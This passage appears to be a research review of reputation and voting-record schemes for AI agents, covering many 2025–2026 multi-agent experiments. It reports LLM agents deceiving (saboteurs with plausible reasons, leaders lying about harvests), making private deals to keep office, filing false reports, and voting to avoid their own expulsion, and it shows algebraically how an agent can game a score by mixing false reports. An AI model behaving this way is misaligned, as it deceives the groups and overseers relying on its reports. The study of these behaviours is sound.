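Other methods leave reputation out of the reward. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation changes how agents use what they learn from one another. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) proposes that an agent model how others respond to it and use the model to work out how its behaviour will affect its later rewards.

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called COOPER, in which agents learn both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. It combines this score with those of its neighbours in a network, chooses a move, and then adjusts its partner's score based on their last two encounters. The record again consists of moves in a game. No rule defines a high score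 as good or a low one as bad, and agents learn only from what they earn in the game.

In one test, a single COOPER agent joined nine agents that defected by default but cooperated with anyone they rated above 0.5. Without the newcomer, the nine would have kept defecting against one another. It learned to cooperate with them until they rated it highly, then rated them highly in return. Its opinions spread through the network, and the others began to cooperate with one another too. In the six-agent voting example, a lone responsible agent only lost points, because the selfish agents ignored its record. The nine agents here were also selfish, but they were willing to cooperate with an agent that had a good reputation.

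Groups made up entirely of COOPER agents had a harder task. In donation games with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, ten agents in a network with a few well-connected hubs cooperated 73 percent of the time. After the same number of training steps, groups of 30 reached 40 percent and groups of 60 reached 34 percent. COOPER still did better than LR2 and than standard learners without a reputation system. Its advantage was moderate in a game where two agents collected coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking the wrong colour.

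Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation fell in larger groups because opinions took longer to spread. When the researchers let agents lie about their scores, cooperation among ten agents dropped from 73 to 47 percent. Public ballots would avoid both the delay and the lying.

The starting score also affected cooperation. Ten agents that began with a neutral opinion of everyone reached 73 percent cooperation, but those that began with the highest possible opinion reached only 38 percent. Song and colleagues think this is because good behaviour could not raise a score already at its maximum. A voting group that gives newcomers a perfect reputation might also struggle to tell them apart from members with a long record of responsible voting.

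Song and colleagues also examined the norm that developed when all ten agents were connected. An agent's score fell by about 1 when its partner helped it and rose by about 1 when its partner refused. The score therefore tracked what an agent had received rather than how it had behaved. Since agents helped partners with high scores and refused those with low ones, two of them would help each other in one round and refuse in the next. They earned 0.2 and then nothing, an average of 0.1 per round, which is half of what they would have earned by cooperating every round.

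Song and colleagues argue that this arrangement is stable because an agent cannot gain by departing from it. But their example covers only an agent that refuses once and then returns to the pattern. Under the simplified rules they give, an agent that always refused would collect 0.5 every second round, an average of 0.25 per round. A norm that agents learn for themselves can therefore reward selfish behaviour, even if it also produces some cooperation.

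## Experiments with language-model agents whose votes are on record

A Q-learner learns the value of a reputation by trial and error. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can use a voting record written in plain words and give reasons for its vote. But the model usually stays fixed during an experiment and only the text it receives changes, so a sentence of instructions can affect the agent's votes as much as the record does.

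### Agents that vote on their own proposals

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had language models draft laws for problems in AI governance, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points. If there was a tie or all the agents voted for themselves, they got 5 points each. Every agent could see all earlier proposals, votes, reasons and scores.

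In groups of ten different models, the share of votes that agents cast for themselves ranged from 3 percent for Gemma 3 to 44 percent for Llama 3. In groups of five copies of one model, it reached 74 percent for Qwen 3 and 87 percent for Llama 2. Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models suppresses self-voting. But the mixed groups were also twice as large. Agents that picked proposals at random would vote for themselves 10 percent of the time in a group of ten and 20 percent in a group of five. That difference is too small to explain Llama 2's 87 percent, but group size could affect votes in other ways.

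The scoring also makes self-votes hard to interpret. When all five agents voted for themselves, they got 25 points between them, the group's highest total, while a group with a clear winner got only 10. In the opening example of three agents with a common stock, universal self-voting meant that no work got done.

It is also unclear whether self-voting lost an agent any support. Llama 3 voted for itself most often in the mixed groups and Gemma 3 least often, yet each won only one of 120 rounds. Agents did tend to return votes. They voted for an agent that had supported them in the previous round 16 percent of the time in mixed groups and 45 percent in same-model groups. Frequent self-voting could inflate the second figure if the measure counts an agent as its own supporter. Because every group voted publicly, the experiment can't show whether visibility made self-voting more or less common.

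### Comparing hidden and visible votes

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied what voters could see in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*. Four models answered graduate-level science questions and voted on which answer to submit. In the standard version, the agents did not see which model wrote each answer or how the others had voted.

When the researchers revealed the names, GPT-5's self-votes rose from 81.0 to 88.4 percent, and ties rose from 14.1 to 23.2 percent of questions. When they instead showed the votes cast so far, agents tended to follow the first voter. The first answer to receive a vote won 67.8 percent of the time, up from 54.1 percent, and some agents cited the existing majority as a reason for their choice.

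This is weak evidence against voting records, because an agent that votes for its own answer may believe it is correct. The agents also kept no memory from one question to the next, so a self-vote could not harm their reputations.

A smaller change had a clearer effect in an experiment by Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They told a model that it was one of twenty people choosing whether to display an apple or a banana, that it preferred one fruit, and that several colleagues preferred the other. The change was in one sentence of the prompt, which described the ballot as either secret or named and visible to everyone.

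Four of six models conformed to their colleagues more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 conformed hardly more often with a named ballot, but did so much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Several models also conformed more if they would keep working with the same colleagues.

The colleagues existed only as text in a prompt, and nothing was at stake, but the result suggests that a public ballot makes these models more likely to vote as others want, whether or not that is the responsible choice. This would help a group with a responsible majority, like the one in the 2008 simulation, but in a mostly selfish group it could lead the few responsible agents to vote with the majority.

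Visibility can also affect whether agents punish. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents watched a player keep all of its $10 instead of sharing it. An observer could give up $2 to take $6 from that player. Observers punished significantly less often when their next partner would not learn of it, though many still did.

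In the public version, the next partner decided how much money to entrust to the observer. Partners at first ignored whether the observer had punished. After the researchers prompted them to consider what kind of person the observer was, they sent about 22 percent more to observers that had punished. Public ballots could create a similar reward for agents that consult voting records, since everyone can see who ranked a selfish agent last. That reward could give agents a reason to keep consulting records, which the scores in the six-agent example did not. However, partners in this experiment rewarded punishment only after they were prompted.

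### Finding the agent that wants no deal

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could identify a saboteur from its votes and statements, and whether doing so helped them. Five parties negotiated over projects that each had five issues, with four options per issue. They took turns proposing a complete deal, and the others voted on it in public and gave reasons. A deal needed four of the five votes, counting the proposer's, so two rejections blocked it. If the parties reached no deal within 15 rounds, the game ended.

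The same parties played 20 games in a row. Each party had private priorities and a minimum score below which it was better off without a deal. One party, the saboteur, secretly wanted every negotiation to fail but had to give plausible reasons for its votes. One or two of the four honest parties were hard bargainers, which held out for more than their minimum. Every game had at least one deal that all the honest parties could accept and could pass without the saboteur's vote.

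Transcripts did not carry over between games. An agent could use the past only through a trust score from 0 to 1 for each of the others, which it updated after every game. The researchers compared three ways of doing this. In the first, the language model counted good and bad acts for a beta score with a forgetting factor. In the second, the model worked through a rubric with five measures:

- Counterfactual blame covers proposals by others that failed by exactly two rejections, so that either rejecting party could have saved the deal. It is the share of these that the party rejected.
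- The outlier rejection rate is the share of a party's votes in which it rejected a deal that the other voters alone would not have blocked.
- Cooperation as proposer is the average share of voters that accepted the party's own proposals.
- The targeted-failure rate is the share of its proposals that failed by exactly two rejections, which might mean that it designed them to fall just short.
- Inconsistency is the share of its votes that contradicted its stated reasons and priorities.

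The agent chose a weight for each measure and combined them into an obstruction score, with low cooperation counting as obstruction. Its new trust in the party was then

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × (1 − obstruction)

All trust scores started at 0.5. An obstruction score of 0.6 would lower a party's trust score to 0.47 after one game and to about 0.42 after five. In the third method, the model chose its own criteria and scored each party directly, using the same update. It gave most weight to whether a party was consistent and willing to compromise, and very little to obstruction.

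Sarker and colleagues counted the saboteur as detected if an honest agent trusted it least, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. In the games with two hard bargainers, agents detected it in at least 82.5 percent of assessments by the fifth game, whichever method they used. Over all 20 games, the best method depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the saboteur about 98 percent of the time with its own criteria but only about 75 percent with the rubric. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with the rubric, at 95.5 percent or more, than with its own criteria, at 75 to 89 percent. With the beta score, both models detected the saboteur about 90 to 95 percent of the time.

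The rubric also led Gemini to distrust the wrong parties. Only 27 to 30 percent of its votes on proposals from parties it distrusted were on the saboteur's proposals, and most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers. This is probably because counterfactual blame treats every rejection alike. If a hard bargainer who wants better terms and a saboteur who wants no deal both reject a proposal, they share the blame equally. A voting record could likewise make a demanding but honest agent look selfish.

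### Knowing a reputation and acting on it

Accurate trust scores alone hardly improved the negotiations. The next table gives the share of games that ended in a deal when Grok agents played with one hard bargainer. Without trust scores, the share was 45.5 percent. In the first column, agents saw their scores but received no advice on using them. In the last, their prompts also explained what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. In the middle column, agents received this advice but were given the scores that agents without advice had formed.

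| How agents formed trust | Scores without advice | The same scores, with advice | Advice from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Sarker and colleagues call the missed opportunity the trust–agreement gap, the difference between the agreement rate a model achieves and the highest rate it could achieve with the same trust scores and the best possible instructions. Nobody can test every instruction, but the first row shows that the gap was at least 30.5 percentage points for the beta score. The last two columns are similar, so most of the improvement came from using the scores better.

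Two controls tested whether the advice helped even when the scores were meaningless. Grok agents reached agreement in 49.0 percent of games when every score was fixed at 0.5 and in 55.5 percent when the scores were random. Neither rate differed significantly from the 45.5 percent without scores. Still, random scores with advice are the fairer baseline for the best result, 68.5 percent with accurate scores and advice. Accurate scores therefore added about 13 percentage points, rather than the 23 suggested by comparison with games without scores.

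Gemini gained less, although it could identify the saboteur more reliably. With one hard bargainer, its agreement rate rose from 36.5 to at most 52.5 percent. With two hard bargainers, no method made a significant difference.

The agents' written reasoning helps explain the gap. Since the saboteur nearly always rejected a reasonable deal, one more rejection was enough to block it. In the games with two hard bargainers, a second rejection blocked such a deal in around 90 percent of Gemini's failed games and up to 48 percent of Grok's. The hard bargainer that cast the second rejection had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8 percent of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

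Carr and colleagues avoided this difficulty by programming responsible agents to rank others by reputation. Language-model agents may need equally explicit instructions. The experiment also tests only identification. The saboteur's goal was fixed, so losing trust could not have changed its votes, and the results don't show whether a bad reputation deters or reforms selfish voters.

Public votes can mislead too, because a dishonest agent can use them to cast suspicion on others. In the party game Werewolf, a few players, the werewolves, secretly work against the rest, and everyone votes in public on whom to exile. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) includes a game between a person and several language models in which five of eight players voted to exile the same player. The next day, two werewolves who had not voted with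 the five used the record against them. One suggested that there were werewolves among the five, and the other demanded that two of them explain their votes. Another player did find the second werewolf's own vote suspicious. One game can't show how often such tactics work, but it does show that players can still argue about motives when the record is accurate.

### When a longer history doesn't help

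Agents may respond differently to a partner's treatment of others than to its treatment of them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared the two using six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They instructed every model to maximise its own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, $2 passes from the higher bidder to the lower one. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly.
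- In the trust game, one player can invest, and the other can then share the return or keep it. They choose at the same time.
- In the public goods game, three players can each contribute to a pool that grows by half before they share it equally.

The games could be one-off or repeated. In the repeated version, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and could see their last three rounds together. In the reputation version, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent moves. A more detailed reputation version also showed the moves of that partner's earlier partners, so a player could tell whether a defection had been a justified response.

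The researchers rescaled the average payoffs so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 |
| Reputation with richer history | 0.23 |
| Reputation with partner's own moves | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |

Reputation therefore helped, but much less than repeated play. The richer history did no better than the simple one and may have done worse, but results varied too much between games to be sure. Shorter histories seemed to work better than longer ones. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly.

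Agents in the reputation version punished bad records but did not reward good ones. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous round. Yet they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Timing may explain part of this, since only first-round partners lack a history. But if the pattern is real, an agent gains little by building a good record.

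These records contain moves rather than votes. Members of a voting group also usually meet again, unlike agents in the reputation version, so an agent can respond both to how another agent treated it and to how that agent treated everyone else. The results for repeated play may therefore be the better guide for a stable committee, while an open group with many newcomers may be closer to the reputation version.

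Two other arrangements did better without any record. In one, players could let a mediator with a published plan choose their moves. In the other, they could sign contracts to pay one another for particular moves. The players proposed the plans and contracts and voted on which to use. Mediators raised the average payoff to 0.70 and contracts raised it to 0.80, but both need an outside party to carry out what the players agreed, and the 2008 design was meant to avoid relying on one.

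### Voting to exclude a member

Cross and colleagues come closest to testing whether the threat of exclusion deters selfish behaviour. In a second experiment, modelled on one with people, four GPT-4o agents each received 10 points and could contribute to a fund. The researchers doubled the fund and divided it equally, so an agent got back only half a point for each point it contributed. The groups changed every round.

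In one version, agents could send notes about a current partner to the agents it would meet next. In another, after reading such notes, they could also vote anonymously to exclude an agent from the next round. Two votes were enough, and an excluded agent earned nothing that round.

The notes alone raised contributions. The power to exclude raised them further, but only after the researchers also prompted each agent for the best strategy to maximise its long-term earnings. Without that prompt, agents presumably gave too little weight to the risk of exclusion. These agents could respond to a threat, whereas the Q-learners in earlier sections changed only after a loss. However, the researchers were looking for prompts to reproduce people's behaviour in the original experiment, so the result shows that language models can respond to a threat, but not that they usually do. The exclusion votes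 were also secret.

Agents can be very reluctant to exclude others. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes an experiment in which five agents shared a fishery for up to twelve rounds, and each needed seven units of fish per round. The agents could propose laws written as short computer programs, including laws to expel members. Software showed voters a law's immediate effects, and the law passed if a majority approved.

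When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws survived without anyone starving in 75.0 percent of runs, compared with 52.5 percent for groups that could not. This difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. Only 2.5 percent of groups that could make laws survived that version without starvation, and none of the others did.

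Agents often proposed expulsion but seldom approved it. Laws whose preview named someone to expel made up 16.9 percent of all proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed, compared with 35.4 percent of proposed catch limits. Rehm then took one expulsion law from the logs and put it to voters in different forms. They approved it 8.3 percent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 54.7 percent when the expulsion would come later and the preview did not show it. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

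These agents were deciding whom to sacrifice when food ran short, which is different from punishing a selfish voter. In a variation closer to a voting record, Rehm told some voters that an expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The law they were voting on met none of these conditions, and support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling voters that the expelled agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points. This suggests that proof of misconduct affects how the models vote. But no voter received such proof, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a bad record would have made expulsion more acceptable.

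The agents also voted selfishly. They sometimes wrote a general law for expulsion and then learned from the preview whom it would expel. In seven of eight models, agents were less willing to vote for their own law if it would expel them rather than someone else. For one version of Qwen 3.5, support was 85 percent when the law would expel another agent and 3 percent when it would expel the agent that wrote it.

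Adding a single sentence could change how often agents accepted their own expulsion. When food was scarcest, they accepted it 34 percent of the time with no added note, 91 percent when reminded of their duty to the community, and 2.5 percent when advised to follow their own interest. Any test of voting records therefore needs the same instructions in every condition, because differences in wording could easily hide the effect of the record. Rehm lists private ballots among the changes that might alter the results.

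A vote to exclude an agent need not involve reputation. In one game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), every agent must name another agent to remove each round, and the group wins if it shrinks to a set size in time. The agents only have to agree on a target, and they have no reason under the rules to choose one that has behaved badly.

### Electing leaders on their past conduct

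Agents can also act on a record when they elect a leader. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight or twenty agents shared a resource for up to six cycles. Four candidates, with personas ranging from altruistic to competitive, wrote plans for managing the resource, and the remaining agents elected one of them as leader.

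Voters chose from a list of plans, but they also had some knowledge of past conduct because their memories included earlier votes, discussions, harvests, winners and plans. The leader saw how much each agent had really taken first and then reported to the group. In half of the runs, the prompts allowed agents to lie in public, so a leader could hide its own excessive harvest, though the true figures could come out in later cycles.

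Across all runs, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. They also harvested 16.7 percent more than groups with a fixed leader. Voters favoured altruistic and other group-minded candidates, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

It is unclear how much of this depended on records. With GPT-4.1, group-minded candidates already did well in the early cycles, when there was little past conduct to judge, so their plans may have been enough. The elected groups also contained candidates instructed to value the group's harvest, which the leaderless groups lacked. In the main GPT-4o runs, a fixed leader with a group-minded persona did better than any of the elected groups, so elections seem to have protected groups from bad leaders without producing the best ones. To measure the effect of records, Faulkner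 and colleagues would have had to compare voters that saw only the candidates' plans with voters that also remembered their conduct.

Voters had even less information in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026). Five agents contributed to a common pool under an elected manager, who could reward or punish them. The manager saw what each agent had contributed, but the others saw only the total. Every five rounds, the manager defended its record and stood for re-election. Groups whose agents all used the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs only 8.3 percent of the time.

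Seyedin and colleagues treat this as a failure of elections, but voters may have had little reason to want a change. Agents in the mixed groups contributed something in at least 99 percent of cases, and they could not check what the manager had contributed.

The agents could also exchange private messages. When the manager was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen made private deals. When the manager earned five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also began offering favours to win or keep the post, and only GPT-4o never did. A public voting record would show how the agents voted after such a deal, but not what anyone had promised them.

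## Scoring voters who are selfish only some of the time

Carr and colleagues' agents judge one another as either selfish or responsible, and in the 2009 simulation a single acceptable vote restored an agent's standing. A mixed voter, which is selfish only some of the time, can exploit this short memory.

This example uses the earlier group of six agents, with three places on each ballot and τ set at six points. Five of the agents always vote responsibly and judge the others only by their latest vote. If the sixth agent also votes responsibly, it collects in about 56 percent of rounds. If it ranks itself first while its record is clean, its chance of collecting in that round rises to 91 percent. The others give it nothing in the next round, but one responsible vote clears its record, and it can then rank itself first again.

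An agent that alternates like this collects in 46 percent of rounds, so it does worse overall than a responsible voter. But it does far better than an agent that always votes selfishly, which never collects once the others have seen its first vote. It can also choose when to vote selfishly, so an agent with an urgent job may be willing to give up a round in which it has nothing to do for a near-certain win now.

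Agents can become mixed voters without planning to. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings for a simulated marketplace, where false claims attracted buyers but also complaints, which lowered the seller's rating. Whenever a rating fell, the software added an instruction to reconsider whatever had hurt the seller's sales. Sellers then made fewer false claims, but they resumed making them once their ratings recovered, unless the instruction was permanent.

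### Reports that work like votes to exclude

A group can respond to voters who are sometimes selfish by scoring the whole record instead of the latest vote. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) compare ways of doing this. Their agents compete under written rules and can report each other for breaking them. An agent that the system removes earns nothing from then on. Agents have a motive to file false reports, because an agent can benefit from losing a competitor even if that competitor did nothing wrong.

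In the two schemes that keep scores, a report adds the reporter's score to a running total against the accused. When the total reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the accused's recent actions and removes the accused if it finds a clear violation. Everyone who contributed to the total then gets a valid or a false report on their record, and the total resets to zero.

A report is therefore much like a weighted vote to exclude an agent, and a false report is a selfish vote. The limit of 2/3 works like the allocation threshold τ, except that reaching it triggers a check rather than immediate exclusion. New agents start with a score of 2/3, so a single report from one of them triggers a check. Agents with a score of 0.5 trigger one only if two of them report the same target.

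A low score reduces an agent's influence but not its resources. The agents also never find out whose reports passed the check, so they can't connect a false report with a loss of influence. The scheme can limit the damage a dishonest voter does, but the voter can't learn from the penalty.

### Three ways to count a false report

Ye and Steinhardt start from the beta score, with starting values that favour the newcomer slightly:

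score = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty)

"Voting Records as Reputation" considers three penalties for false reports. The first counts each false report once, like a valid one. The second counts each false report k times. The third counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, and so on. The table uses the paper's value of k = 3.

| Penalty | Score after 10 valid and 10 false reports | Long-run score if half of all reports are false | Most false reports among 300 without ending below 2/3 |
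|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 12/23, or 0.52 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Three times the weight | 12/43, or 0.28 | 0.25 | 42 |
| Growing | 12/178, or 0.07 | 0 | 9 |

Two agents with the first record could still trigger a check together. Triggering one would take three such agents under the second penalty and ten under the growing penalty.

The first two scores settle at a fixed level for any steady mixture of valid and false reports. If a share p of an agent's n reports are false, it has (1 − p)n valid reports and pn false ones. Once n is large, the starting values hardly matter, and n cancels out of the fraction:

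equal weights: score → 1 − p

k times the weight: score → (1 − p) / (1 − p + kp)

An agent that knows the formula can therefore choose a mix of valid and false reports that keeps its score where it wants it. With equal weights, it can stay above its starting score forever as long as fewer than one report in three is false. With k at 3, the limit is one in seven. Under the growing penalty, any steady share of false reports eventually drives the score towards zero, because the penalty rises roughly with the square of the number of false reports, while the credit for valid reports rises only in proportion to their number.

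The last column of the table applies even to an agent that files all its valid reports before any false ones. With ten times as many reports, such an agent could file ten times as many false ones under equal weights, but under the growing penalty the number would rise only from nine to 30.

### Twelve tests of the growing penalty

Ye and Steinhardt tested the first and third penalties in three simulated environments. In one, agents advertised products and competed for the votes of simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and users chose the better answer. In the last, agents fished in a shared lake.

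Half of the agents in each run were non-compliant. Some were models the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the tests. The others had one of three prompts, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse reports. This made twelve settings, each with eight runs of up to fifteen rounds.

The trained agents broke the rules more often than their compliant counterparts and, in the advertising and chatbot tests, mostly filed false reports. In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. Other advertisers are all equally rivals, but an agent that overfishes harms everyone who uses the lake. An agent's honesty in voting can depend on what is at stake, so a good record in one kind of vote may be of little use in predicting its honesty in another.

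The researchers compared five schemes by how well each removed violators while sparing everyone else. Removing agents at random scores 1 on their measure, and higher scores are better.

| Scheme | Settings in which it did best | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the accused | 0 | 0.74 |
| A model checks every report | 2 | 0.92 |
| As above, and a rejected report removes the reporter | 5 | 0.72 |
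| Scores with equal weights | 1 | 1.25 |
| Scores with a growing penalty | 4 | 1.77 |

The growing penalty came first or second in eleven of the twelve settings. Removing agents for a single rejected report worked very well when dishonest agents filed false reports constantly, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. It did worst in the chatbot test with the trained agents, where its results were worse than chance.

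Ye and Steinhardt did not simulate the second penalty, but they varied k in a smaller set of runs to see how much the heavier weight mattered. With k at 1, the penalty still grew but was not the best choice in any of nine settings, while a k of 3 was best in six. The results varied a good deal, though. With trained agents in the fishery, equal weights scored 7.65 and the growing penalty 4.47, but raising k from 3 to 5 in the smaller set of runs lifted the growing penalty's score to 8.93. The lower score may not, then, mean that the growing penalty was too harsh on agents that mostly report accurately.

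None of the agents had instructions to alternate between honest and false reports, so only the algebra supports using the growing penalty against agents that deliberately mix the two. The algebra covers a single agent and assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

### When honest mistakes add up

The drawback of the growing penalty is that it also applies to honest mistakes. An agent that always reports in good faith and is right 95 percent of the time is still penalized for the other 5 percent.

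| Penalty | Score after 100 reports | Score after 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Three times the weight | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Growing | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Under the growing penalty, the agent is barely above its starting score of 0.67 after 100 reports. Its next mistake takes it below that score, and it can no longer trigger a check alone. After 1,000 reports, it would take four such agents to trigger one. The group ends up ignoring its most experienced members, and an agent that wants to protect its influence does best to report only the most obvious cases or stop reporting.

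Some of those mistakes may be the checker's rather than the agent's, because a report counts as false whenever the checker rejects it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model as the checker so that checking would take little compute. Their simulations were too short for the problem to become serious.

One remedy is to tolerate as many mistakes as an honest agent would be expected to make. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, some satisfied buyers complained by mistake. Honest sellers lost 9 percent of their sales under a strong fixed penalty and 4 percent under an ordinary beta score. They lost no sales when the platform ignored complaints up to a rate slightly above the usual rate of mistaken complaints.

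However, a seller that knows the limit can cheat just below it. Yang and colleagues calculate that even a seller that judged the limit perfectly would do little harm, though it could do more than five times as much if mistaken complaints became four times as common. The language models they told to try this misjudged the limit and lost their ratings. For reports or votes, a tolerance of 5 percent would spare the honest agent in the table, but it would also allow one deliberate false report in every twenty.

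### Letting old votes fade

The group could also apply the growing penalty only to each agent's latest 100 reports. The honest agent's score would then stay at around 0.68 however long it served, and an agent whose reports were half false would still score only about 0.01.

But if the group's memory is limited, the growing penalty no longer stops mixed voters from voting selfishly at a fixed rate. An agent could file five false reports in every hundred indefinitely without ending below its starting score. That is 50 in 1,000, compared with at most 17 if the group remembered everything. The agent would have the same score as the honest agent with a 5 percent error rate. To tell the two apart, the group would have to look at whom the errors hurt, since honest mistakes should not fall mainly on the agent's closest rivals.

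Discounting evidence by its age is riskier. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, and a score without fresh ratings drifts back to a neutral 0.5. In simulations, some agents answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Cairn detected 95 percent of them within the simulated period. Other agents then mostly avoided them, so the evidence against them faded. The other agents then tried them again, and Cairn had to detect them again.

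This got worse when agents refused to use anyone below a certain score. They then produced almost no new ratings, and the system failed to identify most of the agents that always answered wrongly.

A voting group has an advantage, because an excluded agent can still cast ballots that add to its record. If old votes lose weight only as the agent casts new ones, the agent can't clear its record by staying away. It has to vote responsibly in the meantime, which gives the group something in return for forgiving it. Similarly, in *ReDS* (2012), a reputation scheme for networks of computers that look up data for one another, a computer that alternates between good and bad conduct loses chances to do harm while it rebuilds its score.

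### Who decides that a vote was bad?

All these scores depend on someone being able to tell a bad vote from a good one. Ye and Steinhardt's checker compares an agent's actions with written rules. In the 2008 simulation, anyone could compare a vote for a τ of zero with the bank's balance. Many votes have no such test, so a group may instead treat a vote as good if it matches the final decision.

Under this standard, an agent that correctly warns that the stock is running out loses reputation if the majority disagrees. A selfish majority can also raise its own reputation. Suppose that every agent starts with a neutral beta score of 0.5, and three selfish agents outvote two responsible ones ten times in a row. The selfish agents now score 0.92 each and the responsible ones 0.08. If votes count in proportion to scores and two responsible newcomers join, the responsible side has four members against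 three but still loses by 1.17 to 2.75.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a voting system of this kind for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Agents vote on whether to accept each new item. They gain reputation when they vote with the final decision and lose it when they vote against, and votes from agents with better reputations carry more weight. Johnson argues that honest agents will end up with better reputations, but admits that the argument is circular. It assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight, so it shows only that the system reinforces an honest majority where one exists.

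Johnson simulated 100 agents, all simple programs, that judged 1,000 items, half of them good. Five agents reviewed each item. In one population, 40 percent of the agents voted honestly, and in the other, 25 percent did. The rest included agents that approved everything, malfunctioned, copied the voter with the best reputation, or built up trust before abusing it. The table shows the share of accepted items that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

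| | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without hiding votes until voting closes | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Reputation helped, and it helped more when there were fewer honest agents. But the simulation doesn't test a selfish majority that votes together, so this result doesn't answer the objection about majorities. Honest agents, at 25 percent of the population, were still the largest single group. The other 75 percent did not vote as a bloc, and only 20 percent of the population was openly malicious.

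Hiding votes until voting closed made more difference than reputation because it stopped agents from copying one another. The group can still keep a voting record by publishing every ballot afterward.

Johnson also replayed ratings from Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate notes that others have added to posts. For notes with at most 15 ratings, weighting the ratings by reputation matched the platform's verdict 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for a simple majority. For notes with more than 200 ratings, weighting did worse than a simple majority, at 95.0 percent compared with 98.2 percent. A record of past votes seems most useful when few agents vote. This test, too, measured success by agreement with an official outcome.

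### When the majority is wrong

Two other simulations show what happens near the point where honest agents lose control. In Cairn, agents that gave every other agent the lowest rating did almost no damage until they approached half of the population, when the system suddenly began to condemn nearly all the honest agents.

In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had twelve robots vote on what they saw, using reputation tokens as voting weight. Robots that sided with the majority gained tokens, and those that opposed it lost the tokens they had staked. Four robots attacked the system in various ways. They started with a third of all tokens, the most the design could tolerate. In 400 long simulated runs, attackers that voted wrongly generally lost influence, while those that abstained lost it only if the system issued new tokens to the robots that voted. In five runs, however,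 an honest robot's error apparently swung an early vote to the attackers, and the same reward rule then raised their share to more than 60 percent of the tokens.

Agreement is also poor evidence when voters are copies of one another. *MiniRep* (2026) combines the answers of several language models and scores them partly by how widely the models agree, but it counts all copies of one model as a single source. A voting group could count copies this way too if it knew which model each agent ran on.

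Another approach, peer prediction, rewards a report for the information it gives about other agents' reports, not simply for matching the majority. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) combines it with scoring by outcome. Peer prediction needs several reports on the same question. With too few, the system scores by outcome alone and no longer penalises agents for following the crowd before the outcome is known. Peer prediction can also reward agents that coordinate on uninformative answers.

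Votes on τ allow a better standard. Whatever the majority chose, the group could score each agent by how close its vote came to the best value, which the chair works out after each cycle. A selfish majority could still set τ to zero, but votes for zero would be scored as wrong when the stock was short. Rankings of other agents have no comparable test, so strict but honest voters could still come under suspicion there, as honest hard bargainers did in the negotiation experiment.

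### Newcomers and new identities

The score a group gives newcomers limits how severely it can punish anyone who can return under a new name. In Ye and Steinhardt's scheme, an agent with ten valid and ten false reports could raise its score from 0.07 to 0.67 by starting again. The honest agent with 1,000 reports would have the same reason to do so. In their simulations, no agent could join or return, so this could not happen.

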